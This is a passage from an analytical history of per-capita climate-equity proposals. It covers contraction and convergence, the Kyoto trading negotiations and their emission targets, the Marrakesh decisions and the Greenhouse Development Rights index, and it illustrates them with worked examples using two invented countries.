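GCI collected expressions of support for years and was generous about what it counted. *Statements by Organisations* opens with the Africa Group, the bloc of African states in the climate talks, which in August 1997 called for per-capita rights that "fully take into account the reality of population growth". The passage supports equal shares, but it mentions neither a gradual transition nor a convergence year, and it is hard to reconcile with fixing population at a base year. The next year the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, demanded an "equitable" allocation before any emissions trading began. GCI presented this as an application of contraction and convergence, though the passage it quoted doesn't mention population.

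Other entries are weaker still. *Contraction & Convergence*, a later dossier from the Global Commons Institute, lists as support a page from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2010* that only describes the scheme as one of several proposals for sharing the burden. The dossier also quotes Angela Merkel, who made her own proposal in 2007, and calls her the President of Germany, though she was Chancellor. Nothing in the Kyoto Protocol supports Meyer's 2005 claim that the United States had accepted the idea at Kyoto, where Zimbabwe raised it for the Africa Group. The protocol sets limits as percentages of past emissions.

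In October 1998 the European Parliament explicitly endorsed the approach, calling for a binding global limit on emissions and convergence towards equal emission rights per person by an agreed date in the next century. It wanted to start from the Kyoto targets and asked the European Commission and member states to take the lead. The resolution was close to Meyer's scheme, but it placed no duty on any government.

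The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution also supported the scheme. *Royal Commission Calls for Transformation in the UK's Use of Energy* (2000), the news release for its report, calls contraction and convergence the best basis for future international action. The commission wanted emission quotas that would eventually be equal per person, with possible extra allowances for countries with very hot or very cold climates. But it could only advise the British government. In a statement that GCI transcribed in *Cambridge Programme for Industry*, the government said it would be "premature" to commit itself to any particular framework. Parliament later wrote a 2050 target into law, which limits British emissions but gives no other country an entitlement.

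WBGU made the most detailed proposal. It recommended linear convergence by 2050, starting after Kyoto's first targets expired in 2012, with an opt-out for poor countries with low emissions. Participating countries would make the cuts that the others did not. WBGU also recommended political and economic sanctions, when needed, against states that refused to join. According to its press release for *Climate Protection Strategies for the 21st Century* (2003), it submitted the report to the German ministers for research and the environment in November 2003, a week before a climate conference in Milan. The ministers did not have to follow its advice. EcoEquity, a group that campaigned for a fair climate treaty, welcomed the report in *Landmark Study from Old Europe!* (2003) but thought the response of poor countries would be uncertain even if the whole European Union adopted it.

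Australia's federal, state and territory governments commissioned Garnaut's independent review in 2007, and he presented his final report to the prime minister in September 2008. Garnaut later wrote, in a letter that GCI used to raise money, that contraction and convergence was at the core of his proposals. But the *Targets and Progress Review Final Report* of the Climate Change Authority, an official Australian advisory body, describes his version as "modified", partly because it allowed fast-growing developing countries extra emissions growth. The Authority used the modified method to propose a national budget of 10.1 billion tonnes for 2013 to 2050, about seventeen years of emissions at the existing rate.

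None of these bodies could bind a state, and only the Africa Group and the Non-Aligned Movement were made up of governments that would have had to sign a treaty. The Africa Group had asked for equal shares without mentioning a transition, and the Non-Aligned Movement had asked only for an equitable allocation. Support for the transition came mainly from advisers and parliamentarians in rich countries.

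### Too slow for some, too generous for others

Benito Müller, a climate policy researcher, argued that adopting equal shares immediately was feasible, affordable and fair. He complained that contraction and convergence "starts out with a 'grandfathering' allocation", in effect a uniform percentage target. Meyer replied that his scheme starts removing grandfathered rights on the first day, and removes them faster from countries with higher emissions per person.

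The example with a convergence year of 2050 supports part of each view. In the first year the total falls by 1 per cent, Corran's entitlement by 2.5 per cent and Maravel's by almost nothing. The target is therefore not uniform, as Müller claimed. But Corran still gets 11.7 tonnes a person that year and Maravel 2.0. Over the fifty years Corran receives 30 billion tonnes, compared with 11.25 billion under immediate equal shares. The extra 18.75 billion come from grandfathering, and no later payment makes up for them. Emissions before the base year don't count against Corran either. Graßl and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme largely ignores differences in historical responsibility.

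The main defence of the transition is practical. The Royal Commission expected immediate equal shares to seriously damage rich economies, and it doubted that poor countries could afford the extra fuel their quotas would allow them to burn. But a country can sell allowances it does not use, so the second point is a weak reason to withhold them.

Critics on the other side complained that the scheme would give poor countries surplus allowances, or hot air, to sell. Graßl and colleagues found surpluses in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa until about the middle of the century. They estimated that industrialised and former communist countries would pay developing countries an average of $84 billion to $128 billion a year up to 2100. All official aid in 2000 totalled $53 billion. But they also found that trading was small compared with the cuts in emissions, and that the payments did not cover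 what developing countries would have to spend on their own reductions. Building solar power freed up some of the allowances these countries sold, so those allowances represented real cuts.

A convergence date that satisfies one set of critics draws objections from the other, because postponing convergence reduces surplus allowances but prolongs grandfathering. In the example, Maravel has allowances to spare in 2025 only if convergence comes by then, and that date also gives Corran grandfathered rights for the shortest time.

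Convergence in 2050 would also have divided the developing countries. In one of the German scenarios, China and its centrally planned neighbours, which relied on cheap coal, would have had to buy allowances from 2020 onwards, while South Asia would have had allowances to sell. In 1998 GCI had named both India and China as the countries demanding equal entitlements before they would accept emissions trading.

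## How the 1992 convention and the Kyoto Protocol left population out

India had been making that demand since the talks that produced the 1992 convention. The talks opened in February 1991, and delegates elected an Indian diplomat, C. Dasgupta, as one of three vice-chairmen, according to AALCO, an intergovernmental legal body for Asia and Africa. Later that year India told the other governments that the problem was excessive emissions per person, rather than emissions as such. It argued that there would be no threat of global warming if people everywhere had emitted as little as those in developing countries. India said industrialised countries should therefore cut their per-person emissions until these met the rising per-person emissions of developing countries. It named no convergence year, so its proposal was vaguer than the CSE report published that January.

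### What survived in the 1992 convention

According to Down To Earth's *Kyoto's ghost will return*, the talks dragged on for more than 18 months because the European Union and the United States disagreed about how far to cut their carbon dioxide emissions and whether the cuts should be binding. They settled on the loose aim of returning to 1990 levels. That aim measured each rich country against its own past emissions, which is the starting point of grandfathering.

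India's argument influenced the text in two places. In the preamble, governments noted that most past and present emissions came from developed countries, that emissions per person in developing countries were "still relatively low", and that these countries' share of the world total would grow to meet their social and development needs. In Article 3, which lists principles, they agreed to protect the climate "on the basis of equity". The preamble gives a reason for rich countries to act first, but it doesn't say how large any country's share should become. "Equity" could mean equal shares per person, but it could just as well mean cuts based on ability to pay or equal percentage cuts, and the governments that signed did not agree on which.

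Meyer (2008), in *The Economics of Climate Change*, reads much more into these phrases, arguing that the convention already covers convergence and a system for allocating emissions. He quotes the clause about developing countries' growing share as part of Article 3.3, but it is in the preamble, and Article 3.3 is about precaution and cost-effectiveness. Even in Article 3, the clause would not assign any quantity of emissions, since a share can grow without ever becoming equal per person.

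### Berlin and the American Senate

In spring 1995 the parties to the convention met in Berlin and decided that its loose aim for rich countries was "not adequate". They opened talks on a protocol with stronger commitments for Annex I countries and, because developing countries insisted, agreed that the talks would "not introduce any new commitments" for other countries. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), an eyewitness history written for the UN climate secretariat, treats this decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, as the start of the Kyoto negotiations.

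The Berlin Mandate exempted developing countries from new emissions limits, but this also made a per-capita allocation almost impossible to negotiate. Equal shares require a world total and a limit for every country, and the talks could set limits for only about forty. CSE's scheme would have allowed India to emit more than twice as much carbon dioxide as it did, but it would still have imposed a ceiling that India did not have under the mandate.

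Developing countries left open the possibility of accepting emission limits later. Zimbabwe's Chen Chimutengwende, the outgoing president of the Conference of the Parties, set out the conditions when the Kyoto conference opened in December 1997. According to the UNFCCC's official report, he said that binding commitments for developing countries "could not even be envisaged" until governments agreed on a fair system for apportioning emission limits, a path of global reductions and a sustainable future level of emissions. Contraction and convergence has roughly the same elements.

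On 25 July 1997 the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The Senate declared that the United States should not sign a protocol with new limits for Annex I countries unless developing countries also took on specific, scheduled commitments to limit or reduce emissions in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but the United States could not ratify a protocol without the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

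Meyer reads the resolution as a call for contraction and convergence, though it doesn't use the term. He argues that it combines limits for some countries and reductions for others in a single system, and that only equal shares could produce such a system without endless argument. His reading has some logic, because a per-capita treaty would have given India and China limits on the same timetable as the United States. But the senators had not asked for limits based on population, and India could have satisfied the first condition by promising to emit 20 per cent less than forecast. The second condition also counts against his reading, since the senators were unlikely to regard large annual payments for other countries' allowances as harmless.

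In October 1997 President Clinton turned the Senate's demand into a call for "meaningful participation" by developing countries, a term he never defined precisely. At Kyoto the congressman Jim Sensenbrenner, who led a group of American legislators watching the talks, complained to reporters that Vice-President Al Gore had missed a chance to rule out signing any treaty that did not include China, India, Mexico, Brazil and every other country. Sensenbrenner said meaningful participation meant a treaty that was "fair to the United States", according to India Environment Portal's *High anxiety* (1997). Leggett (2000), in *The Carbon War*, counted 63 people at the talks in the delegation of the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group that included American oil companies and car makers.

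### Emissions trading before Kyoto

The dispute about entitlements became acute over emissions trading. The United States had announced in 1996 that it would accept binding limits, and it wanted countries to be able to buy and sell allowances under them. Designing such a market requires deciding who owns the allowances at the start, so the American proposal raised the question that the Berlin Mandate had kept off the agenda.

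At the negotiating session of July and August 1997, the working text on emissions trading contained three alternatives. One rejected trading, another required governments to decide "equitable initial allocations" before trading began, and the third allowed trading under rules drawn from American, New Zealand and European proposals. That October the chairman, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, wrote a consolidated text. Depledge's account of it does not include the demand for equitable allocation. By then the G-77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted to delete the whole article on trading. They objected, among other things, that trading implied the creation of "emission rights" and would turn duties to cut emissions into commercial deals.

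This position was hard for the bloc to combine with India's, because a country that opposes emission rights in principle cannot easily ask for its fair share of them. The two positions are compatible only if developing countries prefer no trading at all, but insist on an equitable division if there is going to be a market.

The conference then put the subject off for ten days, and no official group dealt with trading. On 5 December Estrada said it was "not a good day" to discuss it and adjourned the meeting. Meanwhile, the industrialised countries negotiated a text among themselves, with Canada as broker. They finished it late on the evening of 10 December, the scheduled last day of the conference.

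### The night of 10–11 December 1997

At half past six that evening, Estrada told delegates that the industrialised countries might raise their collective cut from 5 to 6 per cent, but only if the conference settled several other matters, including trading. The final draft came out shortly before midnight. At about one in the morning the Committee of the Whole, in which every country sat, began reviewing it article by article.

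The negotiators reached the paragraph on emissions trading at around half past three. Depledge counted about fifty interventions. China, with support from India, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Nigeria and others, proposed deleting the paragraph and two more on the accounts. Russia, Japan, Australia, Mexico and several small developing countries wanted to keep them. The United Kingdom suggested allowing trading only after the parties had agreed on rules. India argued that developing countries had no emission rights to trade unless somebody gave them a quota, and it brought up entitlements based on emissions per person.

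According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997*, India then accepted the British idea but asked that the rules also cover the "equitable allocation of initial entitlements for such emissions trading". Uganda, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Zimbabwe, Zambia, Iran and Colombia supported India's request. Zimbabwe also wanted to mention a global ceiling for entitlements, based on contraction and convergence. China called equitable rules a matter of human rights.

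The American delegate strongly objected that India's amendment would make the system unworkable. The amendment did not mention population and left the rules to a later meeting, so it would not itself have given any country an allowance. But those rules would have needed consensus, and no country could have traded emissions until India and China were satisfied. The United States had accepted a 7 per cent cut on the understanding that it could trade. The amendment would in effect have given developing countries a veto over trading, the part of the treaty the United States cared about most.

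The small island states also opposed India. They said the amendment would "overload" the paragraph, and compared trading to fishing, where governments issue licences without first settling who is entitled to the fish. The comparison is partly fair, since a market in licences can work while ownership of the sea is in dispute. But India's complaint was that whoever issues the licences still decides who gets paid.

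India's supporters did not all have the same motive. Saudi Arabia had high emissions per person, so equal shares would have cost it money, and its backing makes more sense as an attempt to slow the treaty down. Estrada seems to have suspected this. He recalled that some countries had opposed the 1992 convention and then the Berlin Mandate, warned delegates that they might be about to "blow up" the whole agreement, and suspended the meeting.

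During a break of about half an hour, Estrada moved trading out of the article on emission limits and into its own article, an idea that came from the convention's executive secretary, Michael Zammit Cutajar. The new article permitted trading but left the parties to define the "relevant principles, modalities, rules and guidelines" later. The secretariat's draft put the permission first, but Estrada happened to read the two sentences aloud in reverse order, so the unfinished rules come before the right to trade in the final treaty. He brought down his gavel, and the committee finished its work at 10:15 a.m.

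India's amendment never came to a vote. The parties had no voting rule in force, and the European Union had already withdrawn a proposal, made the week before, to let a three-quarters majority adopt a protocol. The Centre for Science and Environment complained afterwards that India and China "did give in" on trading in the final hours. In return, they got the word "principles" in the new article, which allowed them to raise equity again when the rules were negotiated.

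### Two records of the American reply

The Global Commons Institute also kept a transcript of the session, and Meyer later published extracts under a heading that placed contraction and convergence at the climax of the negotiation. In these extracts, Rungano Karimanzira of Zimbabwe, speaking for the Africa Group, says that "you cannot talk about trading if there are not entitlements". Jonathan Pershing of the United States replies that the proposals by India, and by others who spoke of contraction and convergence, are "elements for the future", perhaps for "a next agreement that we may ultimately all seek to engage in".

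The two records match on what was proposed and by whom, but differ in how much of the American reply they include. The Bulletin reports a strong objection followed by a polite suggestion that parties might return to these ideas. Meyer's extract includes only the suggestion, preceded by an ellipsis. Someone who read only the extract could easily think that the United States had agreed to the idea and merely postponed it. Meyer presented the exchange that way for years, and even wrote of a "consensus" that governments had ignored.

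The extract is useful because it gives Pershing's own words, where the Bulletin only summarises, and they show that he did not reject per-capita convergence as illegitimate. But he had just called the amendment unworkable, at four in the morning, and he gave up nothing by calling it an element for the future. He offered no date and no commitment to negotiate. Depledge, whose history Estrada reviewed, does not mention either amendment in her account of the article on trading. She says only that many developing countries opposed the text and called for further study.

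### What the targets started from

The protocol's limits rest on a simple formula. UNFCCC (1998) printed the official text, in which each Annex I country's "assigned amount" for 2008 to 2012 is:

assigned amount = percentage in Annex B × emissions in 1990 × 5

The five is the number of years in the period. A few former communist countries could choose a different base year. Corran, the rich country in the earlier example, emitted 1,200 million tonnes in its base year. With the American percentage of 93, it would receive 5,580 million tonnes for the five years. If Corran had twice as many people and the same emissions, it would receive the same amount.

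Estrada put a set of percentages to the delegates on 9 December, and they changed a good deal in the following two days.

| Party | Draft of 9 December | Final protocol |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | −8% | −8% |
| United States | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | −4.5% | −6% |
| Canada | −5% | −6% |
| Russia | −5% | 0 |
| Ukraine | −5% | 0 |
| New Zealand | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | +5% | +1% |
| Australia | +5% | +8% |
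| Iceland | +10% | +10% |

(The draft covered three gases and an earlier period, and the final protocol covers six, so the columns are not strictly comparable.)

Kyoto kept the 1990 base but let governments bargain over the percentage, whereas pure grandfathering would have given every country the same one. In earlier sessions governments had discussed formulas with social and economic criteria, but the Bulletin's analysts concluded that in the end the main criterion was how much each government was willing to offer. They likened the process to a bargain-basement auction. In Hansard (1997), the record of the British Parliament, a minister explained the result in the same way, with America moving from zero to 7 per cent and Japan from 2.5 to 6.

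The collective target came out of the same bargaining. During the night Tuvalu's delegate noticed that the draft set a 6 per cent cut, but the national figures added up to 5.2. Estrada answered that 6 had been an estimate, and the drafters lowered the figure in the article. In a per-capita scheme governments agree on the total and then divide it, whereas at Kyoto they reached the total by adding up what each was prepared to do.

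Using 1990 as the base rewarded countries that had emitted a lot that year. In the figures CSE had used, the average American emitted 4.93 tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide. A 7 per cent cut leaves about 4.6 tonnes, thirteen times the Indian average at the time. Australia also benefited from a clause that let countries whose land use had been a net source of emissions in 1990 count emissions from clearing land in their base. A country that emitted 400 million tonnes from fuel and industry and 100 million from clearing forest would have a base of 500 million tonnes. With a target of 108 per cent, it could emit 540 million tonnes a year, so if it stopped clearing land, it could increase all its other emissions by 35 per cent and still comply.

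Russia did even better. The World Energy Council estimated that emissions in the former communist countries had fallen 31 per cent below their 1990 level as their economies collapsed. A target of 100 per cent of 1990 emissions therefore gave Russia a large surplus that it had done nothing to earn. European delegates and environmental groups called this surplus hot air, and there was a rumour at the conference that the United States had agreed to buy 800 million tonnes of it. Critics later raised the same objection to contraction and convergence. But governments at Kyoto accepted Russia's surplus, which was based on 1990 emissions, so hot air alone cannot explain why they refused a rule based on population.

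The protocol also made the numbers hard to change. Parties can adopt an amendment to Annex B "only with the written consent of the Party concerned". Even if every developing country voted for a per-capita formula in a later period, it could not change the American figure unless the United States agreed in writing.

### Why countries without targets had nothing to sell

Under Kyoto, allowances are parts of a country's assigned amount. Only countries with a percentage in Annex B have an assigned amount, and only they can take part in trading under the protocol's article on it. India has no percentage in Annex B, so it received nothing for its low emissions, whereas CSE's scheme would have paid it for its unused share.

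Developing countries could instead sell credits through the protocol's clean development mechanism, under which a rich country pays for a project in a poor one and counts the avoided emissions towards its own target. The credits depend on a reduction below what would otherwise have been emitted, so a steelworks can earn them by replacing an old furnace, but a village that has never had electricity can't because it has no emissions to reduce.

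A draft article would also have let developing countries take on limits voluntarily, and earlier drafts of the trading article would have let those that did so trade allowances. Most developing countries turned this down. The United States offered "growth targets", which would let emissions rise, and promised volunteers new resources through the market. South Korea, Argentina, Mexico and the small island states were interested. China objected that a commitment voluntary in name would still fix a level of emissions. Uganda predicted that the commitments would stop being voluntary after some years, and India said they would create a category of country not found in the convention. Estrada found no consensus and deleted the article.

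The Bulletin linked the two disputes. It called India and China's opening of the debate on trading a "clever play" that delayed the market, signalled their opposition to voluntary limits and wore out supporters of the article on those limits. On this reading, the demand for equitable allocation of entitlements was partly a tactic against the article. But the article may already have been lost. The chairman of the G-77 had let it pass without comment in the bloc's own meeting because, he said, Estrada had assured him that it would not get through. India had also argued for convergence since 1991, well before the article was proposed.

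The episode shows that a tradable allowance was not enough for India and China. A growth target would have come from bargaining over their projected emissions, as the rich countries' targets had come from bargaining over past emissions, and accepting it would have meant conceding that population did not matter. They preferred having no limit to accepting one set that way. It is uncertain whether they would have accepted a ceiling based on population, because nobody with the power to grant one offered it. The Global Commons Institute attributed a demand for equal entitlements to them, but this was a condition for agreeing to other countries' emissions trading, and setting that condition was much easier than promising to stay under a ceiling of their own.

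### From the drafts of 2000 to the Marrakesh decisions

The parties had planned to settle the trading rules by the end of 1998 but were still negotiating when they met in The Hague in November 2000. In the meantime, the G-77 had put equity back into the drafts. Down To Earth's *Southern proposals on equity mysteriously disappear* compares two versions of the texts on the project-based mechanisms, three and a half weeks apart.

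The version of 3 October 2000 defined equity to include per-capita entitlements to the atmosphere. It called on developed countries to contract their emissions while emissions per person in rich and poor countries converged, and to link both to stabilising greenhouse gases. It also required the clean development mechanism to rest on "equitable developmental rights" and not to freeze existing inequalities. All of this was in square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed. By 27 October the chairmen of the negotiating groups had cut it to a single paragraph on equity and the need to reduce inequalities per person, dropping the call for contraction and the developmental rights.

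In The Hague the Nigerian delegation, speaking for the G-77, protested that a chairman had no authority to delete a proposal over the objection of the government that made it. Down To Earth agreed, but conceded that the longer version had only affirmed principles and created no obligation for industrialised countries. Developing countries therefore lost a definition they could have cited in later talks, but no allowances.

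The Hague conference collapsed, and in March 2001 President Bush rejected the protocol. The remaining governments reached a political deal in Bonn that July and adopted the detailed rules in Marrakesh in November. Two sentences in the preamble to their decision on the principles of the trading mechanisms derive from India's demand. In the first, the parties recognise that the Kyoto Protocol "has not created or bestowed any right, title or entitlement" to emissions on Annex I countries. In the second, they emphasise that Annex I countries are to cut emissions at home in a manner "conducive to narrowing per capita differences" between developed and developing countries.

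The denial of entitlement addressed a real fear that, if the assigned amounts of 2008 to 2012 became the property of the countries that held them, later negotiators would have to start from them and grandfathering would be permanent. An American account of Kyoto in The Planning Report (1997) had referred to "the new emissions rights which will be created". The parties now put on record that they had created no such rights. This had little effect on the market, because countries could still buy, sell and save their allowances without fully owning them. Congress had likewise declared in 1990 that American permits for sulphur dioxide were not property rights, and power companies still traded them.

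The sentence on per-capita differences gives no country an amount, though it sounds closer to convergence. Suppose Corran cuts its emissions from 12 tonnes a person to 11.9 while Maravel stays at 2. The difference has narrowed, so Corran has acted consistently with the sentence. The difference would also narrow if Corran cut to 2 tonnes, or if it met a target based entirely on its 1990 emissions. Because the sentence sets no convergence year or final level, nobody can use it to calculate what Corran may emit in a given year, and it doesn't mention an allowance for Maravel.

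The sentence is also legally weak because it is in the preamble, where parties explain their reasons, and no rule in the decision makes a country's right to trade depend on it. The decision itself had a legal basis, since the protocol authorised the parties to define principles for trading. But an industrialised country whose emissions per person rose would have been in breach only if it exceeded its assigned amount, which was calculated from its 1990 emissions.

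The American withdrawal did not help India either. Without the United States, the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified it, because ratification had to come from Annex I countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. Russia had no reason to give up its favourable allocation. Under the Marrakesh rules it could sell its surplus allowances, while India still had none.

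## Greenhouse Development Rights, which counted people by income

Kyoto's limits ran only until 2012, so by 2007 governments and campaigners were arguing about what should replace them. EcoEquity, the campaign group that had welcomed the German plan for convergence by 2050, had by then given up on equal shares. In *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* (2007), Baer and Athanasiou of EcoEquity and Kartha of the Stockholm Environment Institute proposed that countries divide the cost of dealing with climate change rather than the right to emit. A year later, Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues revised the data and the formula in *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*. They acknowledged that their scheme had grown out of contraction and convergence.

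### Why equal shares no longer seemed enough

Part of the reason was that little room for emissions remained. Baer and colleagues chose a path on which world emissions peak in 2013 and fall to 80 per cent below their 1990 level by 2050, which would still leave a 14 to 32 per cent risk of passing 2 °C. They assumed that the Annex I countries would cut their own emissions by 90 per cent by 2050, more than any of them was proposing. Developing countries would still have to start reducing their emissions before 2020, and by nearly 6 per cent a year, while their average income was about a third of the rich countries' level. Even if rich countries stopped emitting altogether, the extra room would be small. Baer and colleagues concluded that "the equal sharing of almost-exhausted resources is not equitable". Whatever their share, poor countries could no longer develop by burning fossil fuels, and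 they needed money for a different kind of energy.

This argument is stronger for China than for India. A smaller carbon budget makes each allowance scarcer and more expensive, so a country with very low emissions could sell its surplus for more. China had no such prospect, since in one of the German scenarios it would have been buying allowances from 2020. Baer and colleagues thought that the main obstacle to equal shares now lay in relatively high-emitting developing countries like China, although the rich countries had traditionally been the ones to resist. (Other researchers kept equal shares and counted them cumulatively over many decades.)

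They also objected to national averages. Under equal shares, a rich Indian's emissions use up allowances that India holds because of its poor. Baer and colleagues gave the example of Mukesh Ambani, then the world's fourteenth richest man, who was building a 60-storey home in Mumbai with parking for 168 cars. They wrote that people like him could "hide behind the poor" in their own country. CSE's five steps had not separated luxury emissions from survival emissions. The new scheme used income to do so within each country.

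### From incomes to an index

The first step is to set a development threshold, an income below which people owe nothing for climate policy. Baer and colleagues started from research by the economist Lant Pritchett, who found that malnutrition, infant deaths and poor schooling become uncommon at about $16 a day. They raised that by a quarter, to $20 a day or $7,500 a year. (All the incomes are adjusted for price differences between countries.) The threshold applies to each person, so a rich person in a poor country is above it.

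A country's capacity is the sum of its residents' income above the threshold. Someone who earns $10,000 adds $2,500, and someone who earns $5,000 adds nothing. Baer and colleagues compared two invented countries, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. In one, everyone earns $5,000, so the country has no capacity. In the other, 99 per cent of people earn $1,000 and the rest earn $401,000, which gives a capacity of $3.9 billion, nearly four-fifths of the national income. An equal per-capita allocation would treat the two countries identically.

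Responsibility is a country's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels since 1990, minus those from consumption below the threshold. Baer and colleagues had no data on emissions by income for every country, so they assumed that emissions within a country rise in proportion to income. They also left out deforestation and methane. Brazil, which had come second in CSE's ranking largely because of its burning forests, accounts for under 2 per cent of the index.

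The last step combines each country's share of world responsibility (R) with its share of world capacity (C):

index = a × R + b × C

The weights a and b add up to 1, and Baer and colleagues set both at 0.5. The project later credited the general idea to Kirk Smith, who had set out a similar index with two co-authors in 1993. The results for 2010 and after are projections, given as percentages of the world total.

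| | Population, 2010 | Capacity, 2010 | Responsibility, 2010 | Index, 2010 | Index, 2020 | Index, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5 | 29.7 | 36.4 | 33.1 | 29.1 | 25.5 |
| European Union | 7.3 | 28.8 | 22.6 | 25.7 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| China | 19.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| India | 17.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

China's share nearly triples in twenty years because so many of its people are forecast to rise above the threshold. Only about 6 per cent of Indians were above it in 2010.

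Population still counts in this scheme, because each person's first $7,500 of income is exempt. Suppose two countries have the same emissions and each has a national income of $100 billion, spread evenly, but one has 2 million people and the other 4 million. The first has a capacity of $85 billion and the second $70 billion, so the more populous country owes less. A treaty that used the index to set emission limits would therefore contain a per-capita entitlement, though an indirect one. Unlike in CSE's version, nobody can sell the unused part, so India earns nothing from the $6,500 of exemption that a villager on $1,000 a year leaves unused.

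### The American obligation

The index can set either payments into a world fund or limits on emissions. If climate policy cost 1 per cent of world income in 2020, or $944 billion, the United States would owe 29.1 per cent of the cost. Its share would be $275 billion, about 1.5 per cent of American income. An American earning $60,000 would pay $921 that year if the government divided the bill by the same rule. China would owe $98 billion and India $11 billion.

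To turn the index into emission limits, Baer and colleagues first forecast each country's emissions without new climate policy. From these they subtracted the cuts that would pay for themselves, counting all of them for Annex I countries and half for the others. The sum of these forecasts exceeds the safe path by 3,700 million tonnes of carbon in 2020, and the index divides this gap among countries:

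national limit = forecast emissions − (index × world gap)

The forecast for the United States is 1,640 million tonnes. Its share of the gap is 29.1 per cent of 3,700 million, or about 1,080 million, which leaves a limit of 560 million, about 60 per cent below American emissions in 1990. Baer and colleagues thought that very ambitious policies, with emissions falling by 6.7 per cent a year, might cut about 600 million tonnes at home. The United States would have to pay for the other 480 million abroad. By 2030 the world gap is 8,000 million tonnes and the American share is 2,040 million, more than the country would be emitting. The limit is then below zero, so the United States would have to pay for cuts elsewhere even if it emitted nothing. The European Union's limit falls below zero around 2022.

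The earlier example of Corran and Maravel shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone in Maravel earns the average income of $5,000, so the whole obligation falls on Corran. Corran's forecast emissions stay at 1,200 million tonnes, Maravel's rise from 1,800 million to 2,500 million, and the limit for both is 2,400 million. The gap is 1,300 million tonnes, which is 100 million more than Corran emits. Most of the gap comes from growth in Maravel, but only people in Corran have the income to pay for closing it. Equal shares would have given Corran a limit of 240 million tonnes, and dividing emissions by population can never produce a limit below zero.

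Poorer countries can meet their obligations at home. China's share of the gap in 2020 is about 380 million tonnes, and other countries would pay for roughly another 350 million tonnes of cuts there. India's share is only 45 million tonnes, and foreign funding would cover most of the cuts there.

Maravel's result depends heavily on the forecast. If its emissions were expected to stay at 1,800 million tonnes, that would be its limit, which is less than the 2,160 million it would get under equal shares. A poor country that expects to stay poor can therefore do worse under this scheme than under CSE's. Forecasts are also easy to inflate. Baer and colleagues expected "plenty of gaming" over them, but argued that negotiators always compare an offer with what would have happened anyway, and that published forecasts would at least make the comparison public. At Kyoto, developing countries had already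 rejected voluntary growth targets, which would have relied on the same kind of forecast.

### What happens when the settings change

A higher threshold moves the burden towards rich countries. If one person earns $10,000 and another earns $50,000, the first accounts for 5.6 per cent of their combined capacity with a threshold of $7,500, but only 2.4 per cent with a threshold of $9,000. With no threshold, each country's share of capacity would equal its share of world income. On the 2010 figures, India's share would rise from 0.7 to about 5 per cent and China's from 5.8 to about 12 per cent, while the American share would fall from 29.7 to about 21 per cent.

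The first edition used a threshold of $9,000, and Baer and colleagues then put the index at 34.3 per cent for the United States, 26.6 for the European Union, 7.0 for China and 0.3 for India. The second edition lowered the threshold by $1,500, which should have raised China's share, but the share fell to 5.5 per cent because other revisions had a larger effect. The World Bank had published new price data showing that earlier figures greatly overstated the size of developing economies, and the formula and base year had also changed.

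The start year affects only the responsibility half of the index. Baer and colleagues chose 1990 because the first report of the UN's scientific panel on climate made the danger widely known that year. They admitted that an earlier year could be defended, since advisers to President Johnson knew of the risk in the 1960s. An earlier start would raise the industrialised countries' share and lower that of developing countries, because industrialised countries began burning fossil fuels on a large scale much earlier. At the default weights, a four-point rise in a country's responsibility share raises its index by two points.

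The weights matter less than the dispute over them might suggest. The capacity and responsibility columns in the table are the two extremes, so the American index for 2010 lies between 29.7 and 36.4 per cent whatever the weights. Europe prefers more weight on responsibility and the United States more on capacity, because Europeans emit less for each dollar they earn. For the same reason, at a world cost of 1 per cent of income in 2020, someone earning $30,000 would pay $395 in the United States and $177 in Sweden.

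### Objections, and what the scheme's authors answered

A formula with so many settings can look arbitrary. Baer and colleagues answered that governments would have to negotiate each one, that the range of sensible thresholds was not very wide, and that the scale of the obligations would not change much. The table supports them for the United States, which has the largest share at either extreme of the weights. But at a world cost of $944 billion, each percentage point of the index is worth more than $9 billion a year, so governments would fight over every setting. They would bargain over a threshold instead of the percentages they bargained over at Kyoto, though the result would at least be one rule for everyone.

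The payments were also far larger than anything rich countries had agreed to. Baer and colleagues replied that the sums were large because a safe path required steep emissions cuts, and that rich countries' past emissions had made the cuts steep. They added that the fifteen biggest military budgets together came to just over 2 per cent of world income. If a country growing at 2 per cent a year spent 2 per cent of its income on the climate, its income per person would double in 2044 instead of 2043. This shows that rich countries could afford to pay, but it gives their voters little reason to. Baer and colleagues also wrote that many Americans saw such transfers as an explosive threat to climate action at home. The United States Senate had opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, and an annual bill of $275 billion would have been easy for opponents to attack.

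The scheme went further than Kyoto toward meeting the Senate's other demand, because one formula covers all countries and the division between Annex I and the rest disappears. In 2010 the average person above the threshold would owe $933 in Singapore, which had no limit under Kyoto, and $88 in Ukraine, which had one. Baer and colleagues thought voters in rich countries would never pay their share unless the wealthy in India and China paid theirs. But this was what the governments of developing countries least wanted to hear, because they had refused new commitments since Berlin. Baer and colleagues argued that the right to development belongs to people rather than countries, and that exempting a poor country's millionaires does not help its poor.

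They did not expect to win that argument soon. They conceded that perhaps no sizeable developing country would accept a binding commitment, and proposed a trust-building period that would end by about 2015. Until then, rich countries would take on binding targets and pay for cuts abroad, while developing countries acted voluntarily. For its first few years, the scheme would therefore have kept the division of duties that the Senate had rejected. Baer, Fieldman and colleagues (2008) admitted in *Greenhouse Development Rights* that the obligations were larger than either rich or poor countries seemed prepared to accept, but hoped the formula might be "fair enough" to break the deadlock.

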